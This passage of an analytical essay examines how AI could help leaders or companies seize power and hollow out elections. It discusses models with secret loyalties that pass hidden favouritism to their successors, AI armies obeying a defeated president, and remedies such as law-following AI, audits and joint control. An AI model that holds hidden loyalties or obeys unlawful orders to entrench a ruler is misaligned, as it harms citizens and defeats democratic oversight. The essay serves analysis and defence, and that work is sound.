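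Secrecy matters because people usually resist a seizure of power only once they can see it. When Fujimori closed Peru's Congress, there were tanks in the street, but changing whom a military AI system obeys might take only a software update that the public might not see.

### A head of government whose systems obey him

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a head of state who brings AI systems into the government and armed forces and has developers train them to be loyal to him rather than to the constitution. Nothing dramatic happens at first, but when he later cancels an election, much of his government consists of systems that will break the law for him.

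This ruler exploits the fact that a vote removes him only if he leaves or somebody makes him. He also benefits from the time between elections, because he can change the AI systems' training early in his term, when few people are paying attention. He loses no votes over the change if nobody finds out about it.

A ruler would not have to automate the whole army. Small forces have sometimes taken over countries because other units believed the outcome was already decided and stayed in their barracks. With a few thousand armed drones and control of the news, he might do the same.

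Someone outside the government could also gain control of its systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of secret loyalties, where a model appears to work normally but favours a particular person or company. A chief executive might have such a loyalty built into a model, which could then pass it on to the successors it helps build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the person it favours.

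### A company that outgrows the state

A company might become so rich that it would not need to seize a government. According to Hadshar's profile, every company today accounts for less than 1% of the world's income. If one started at 1% and doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would produce as much as the rest of the world in about seven years, less than two presidential terms. No company of that size has ever grown so fast, and this one would also have to stop rivals from copying its technology the whole time.

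It could gain a lot of political power well before then. In Hadshar's fictional example, the US government puts all AI development under a secret council. A company called Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and he drops the idea.

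Voters can't remove Apex's executives, because company executives aren't elected. They could replace the president, but the next president would get advice from the same models. Voters may also be using assistants made by Apex.

Governments can come to depend on a company for more than advice. A November podcast from Forethought (2026), the research group where Davidson works, discusses how Elon Musk's SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's space launch capacity. A government that could reach orbit only on one company's rockets would find it hard to punish that company.

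### Citizens whose work no longer matters

Kulveit and colleagues call their slower process gradual disempowerment. They argue that elections are only one of the reasons governments serve their citizens. Another is that healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and 20% from taxes on AI companies. A policy that makes people 10% poorer costs it about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies provide the 80% instead, the same policy costs it only about 2%. Voters may still punish the government for the policy, but it has much less financial reason to avoid it.

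Some oil-rich countries already work this way. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on income from a resource rather than on taxes from their people, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is the obvious exception. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its institutions may have protected it, or 30% may be too small a share to undermine democracy. Today's democracies have more reason for confidence if institutions alone protected Norway than if the small share did, because AI could eventually supply far more than 30% of a government's revenue.

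Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the right to vote. She imagines parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer citizens the largest payments. Meanwhile, a few very rich people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. Each vote still counts, but citizens are voting on the payments and have to accept everything else that comes with them.

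Automating government might also make its decisions harder to understand and challenge, as Bertsou and colleagues warn in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they compare rule by human experts with decisions by AI. A voter who can't tell why the state refused her a permit won't know which official to blame.

### The same defeat in two states

Suppose a president loses an election by 53% to 47%. The count is honest, every polling station publishes its results, and the electoral commission declares his opponent the winner, but he announces that he is staying in office.

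A ruler who loses an election and tries to stay in office needs the help of many people if the army and civil service are human. Suppose ten people hold posts he can't do without, such as the army chief, the head of the police and the treasury official who pays them both. Each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop him. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If staying is worth 100 to him, being stopped is worth minus 100 and leaving quietly is worth 0, then trying to stay is worth about minus 30 on average, and he is better off leaving.

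In the other state, AI systems that obey the president fly the drones, guard the ministries, pay salaries and monitor telephones. The election result is just as public, and his opponents know that they are the majority. But he doesn't depend on officers who might abandon him if they expect other officers to do the same. If AI also does most of the work in the economy, a general strike does him little harm. He can stay in office as long as he wants unless a foreign government or an armed uprising stops him.

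The votes are the same in both states. In the state run by humans, the result takes effect because the people with the power to enforce it would rather support the winner, follow the law or protect themselves than back the loser. The automated state has replaced those people with AI.

Partial automation can change the ruler's decision. If AI takes over four of the ten posts, the chance that the remaining six people all obey is about 53%, and staying in power is the better choice for him. These figures are invented, and real commanders don't decide independently, since each tries to guess what the others will do. A clear election result may therefore turn them all against him at once, as it seems to have done in Belgrade in 2000.

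Fearon's model leads to a similar conclusion. A party with a 90% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 30% of the country's wealth prefers elections if it can win at least 63% of them. If an automated army raises the party's chance of winning the fight to 95% and cuts the damage to 5%, the party prefers elections only if it can win at least 90% of them.

All this assumes that the systems obey the president, and somebody else might control them.

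| Who controls the automated army and civil service | What happens when the beaten president orders them to keep him in office | What the election result then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The president | They obey him | Whether he chooses to leave |
| The company that built them | Its owner decides whether they obey | What the owner wants, and what each side offers him |
| The president, the legislature and the courts jointly | They do nothing unless the others agree | Whether the others are independent of him |
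| Nobody, because they follow the law whoever gives the order | They stop obeying him when his term ends | Who decides what the law says about the result |

Voters could be quite safe in the last of these states, perhaps safer than with human soldiers. Copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so if one refuses an unlawful order, they probably all refuse. But if the training is wrong, they may all obey. The thousands of people in a human army might each judge the order differently, while an automated army's response could depend entirely on a decision that engineers made years earlier.

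The winner of an election also inherits the government's AI systems. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that when governments use AI to check official decisions with stable, repeatable tests, later officeholders can study the tests and learn what will pass. Reforms that make an administration easier to oversee may therefore make it easier to exploit. A president who expects his successor to control an obedient army also has one more reason not to hand it over.

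### How well the argument holds up

Today's AI systems could not do most of this. Hadshar writes that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only the sort of power concentration that history has already seen. Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. In one survey cited in her profile, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate every occupation only by 2116. Armed forces also tend to be slow to buy new technology.

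Hadshar answers that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and that she would be more comfortable with steady progress. An army that avoids AI for years and then rushes to adopt it because a rival has won't have learned how to check it. Her reply is fair, but it is still a forecast. AI's present limits show that the danger isn't immediate, and voters and legislators could use the time to prepare.

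A would-be dictator might also distrust his own AI systems. If developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend, he can't be certain that an AI army won't turn on him, just as he couldn't be certain of human officers.

Competition is another reason for doubt, because if many firms have similar systems, none of them can easily outgrow the rest of the world. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the best models anyone can download were about three months behind the best private ones on average. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) describes two possible futures, a market with many small providers and a market with a few dominant companies.

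But anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and the LessWrong post notes that a handful of companies control the supply. Having more chips may also matter more than it used to. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought in November 2026, James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, far beyond the amounts they used in training. If so, two groups with the same model could get very different results depending on how many chips they have. Competition between companies also does little to stop a president who commands the only army, because citizens can't force him out even if they have excellent AI models at home.

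Governments have considerable power over companies, at least for now. They can block exports of chips, cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest an executive. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It showed that a supplier can refuse a government, much as an officer can, and that the government can penalise the supplier for refusing.

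Stricter government control of AI companies makes it less likely that a company will become more powerful than the state, but it doesn't restrain a head of government. Hadshar's profile acknowledges that such control could make it easier for officials to seize power. Voters need some way to restrain whoever controls the AI systems, whether that is a company or the government.

The best reason for optimism is that almost everyone stands to lose from a ruler who no longer needs them. Generals, judges, billionaires and rival politicians would all have less power, and they have the means to resist him today. But they would have to recognise what was happening in time and trust each other enough to act. The ruler can also offer some of them a place on the winning side, as Montesinos did in Peru. It therefore matters a great deal how much of this happens in the open.

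*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI might make legal action cheaper for ordinary people and convey their interests to government more often than occasional elections do. AI could also make audits much cheaper, which would help people see more of what officials do. Brazil's auditors had reported on so few municipalities by the 2004 election that a mayor whose chance of re-election would fall by 14 percentage points after a bad report faced an added risk of only about one point. If AI could help auditors reach every town, the added risk would be the full 14 points. If his next term is worth 100 to him and his discount factor is 0.8, the vote would then deter abuses worth up to about 11, instead of less than 1.

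Those auditors also inspected building works and listened to complaints, which would be harder to do with software. More importantly, an audit only works if officials hand over the records and allow the findings to be published, so AI audits would probably do the most good in countries whose governments already accept being checked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a separate objection to the claim that citizens will gradually lose their influence. He argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. People who are losing their jobs and influence can be expected to organise, and conflict over AI could change its course long before AI replaces them. The November 2026 votes against data centres support his argument, since voters reacted strongly while most still had jobs.

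Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies could weaken this resistance by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This could happen, but they don't show that it would overcome a determined public. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove a permanent loss of control, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the means of correcting it would fail. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most convincing where AI replaces the people who would do the correcting, such as soldiers, and weaker where voters could still elect a government that raised taxes on AI companies.

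Pensioners also pose a problem for the gradual account. They mostly don't work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Hadshar agrees that people value the right to vote for its own sake, but doubts they will keep doing so as AI increasingly shapes what they read. The case of pensioners suggests that votes alone can secure an income, but it is weaker evidence about whether votes would give people control over an army or foreign policy.

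### What the remedies would add to elections

If AI replaces people who might have refused unlawful orders, one remedy is to design the AI to refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties on AI agents much as it does on people, and require developers to design agents that obey them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a Lawfare article by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), argues that governments should verify this before giving such agents any official power. The agents would have to obey the law even when told to break it. For an election, this would mean that AI agents doing the work of soldiers and clerks stopped obeying a president on the day his term ended.

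*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the law can hold an AI agent to duties when it isn't a legal person, and whether law-following AI is technically feasible. The technical question is more pressing for elections, because a model might follow the law in every test and still break it when an election is at stake.

Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would have to work out what the law was. Orbán changed Hungary's constituencies through votes in parliament, so a civil service of law-following AI systems would have carried out the changes. In Venezuela, the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner. A system that treated that declaration as final would have defended him against the people who had collected the real tallies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that AI follow legal principles and methods as well as rules.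 That might help against a ruler who keeps to the letter of the law, but it would also give the people who train the model more say over what the law means.

Governments could also divide control of AI systems. The LessWrong post suggests requiring several parties to approve the most consequential actions, and perhaps giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check each other. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, says Hadshar favours ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI.

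Suppose the president, the legislature and the highest court would each wrongly approve a seizure of power 30% of the time. If all three have to agree and they decide independently, the chance of approval falls to about 3%. If any two are enough, it is about 22%. But if one party has filled all three with loyalists, they may approve together, which keeps the chance near 30%. Joint control of AI systems therefore works best where elections and courts are already healthy. It would be too slow for defence against a sudden attack, but it could apply to decisions to use force inside the country or to change whom the AI systems obey.

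Voters can't respond to any of this unless they know about it. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI systems that could pose serious cyber threats. The order led to a voluntary review of new models, but the benchmarks for deciding which models the review covers are classified. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* concludes that the public doesn't yet have much basis for an informed opinion.

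A rule that covers only the release of a model can make this worse. In an article carried by the campaign group Encode, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that extra barriers to release would lengthen the time companies have advanced models that outsiders can't examine. A rule could instead require companies to disclose when they start using a powerful model internally and what work they give it. A journalist or an opposition party could then raise the alarm months earlier, perhaps before an election.

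Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could check whether those disclosures are true and look for secret loyalties, which no voter could detect. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours a company. It has much less incentive to catch one that favours the president, so the evaluators should also report to the legislature or a court. They would also need a lot of computing power. If Tillman is right that models keep improving as they use more of it, an evaluator with too little will underestimate what the company's own staff can do with the same model. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September promises outside auditors, but no law requires them.

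Employees may know things that an evaluator never sees, such as why someone ordered a change to a model's training. Laws that protect whistleblowers make it safer for them to speak, but fewer employees means fewer possible whistleblowers. If 100 people know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, that chance falls to about 10%. Even if stronger protection doubled each person's chance of reporting, the total would rise only to about 18%.

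A more direct remedy is for legislatures to require that humans hold the posts where a refusal matters most. The president who lost by 53% to 47% needed ten people, and would have left office if humans still held at least seven of those posts. Keeping them there would be somewhat slower and more expensive, and a government that feared a faster rival would be tempted to replace them. That might be the last decision that they, and the voters they could have protected, were able to influence.
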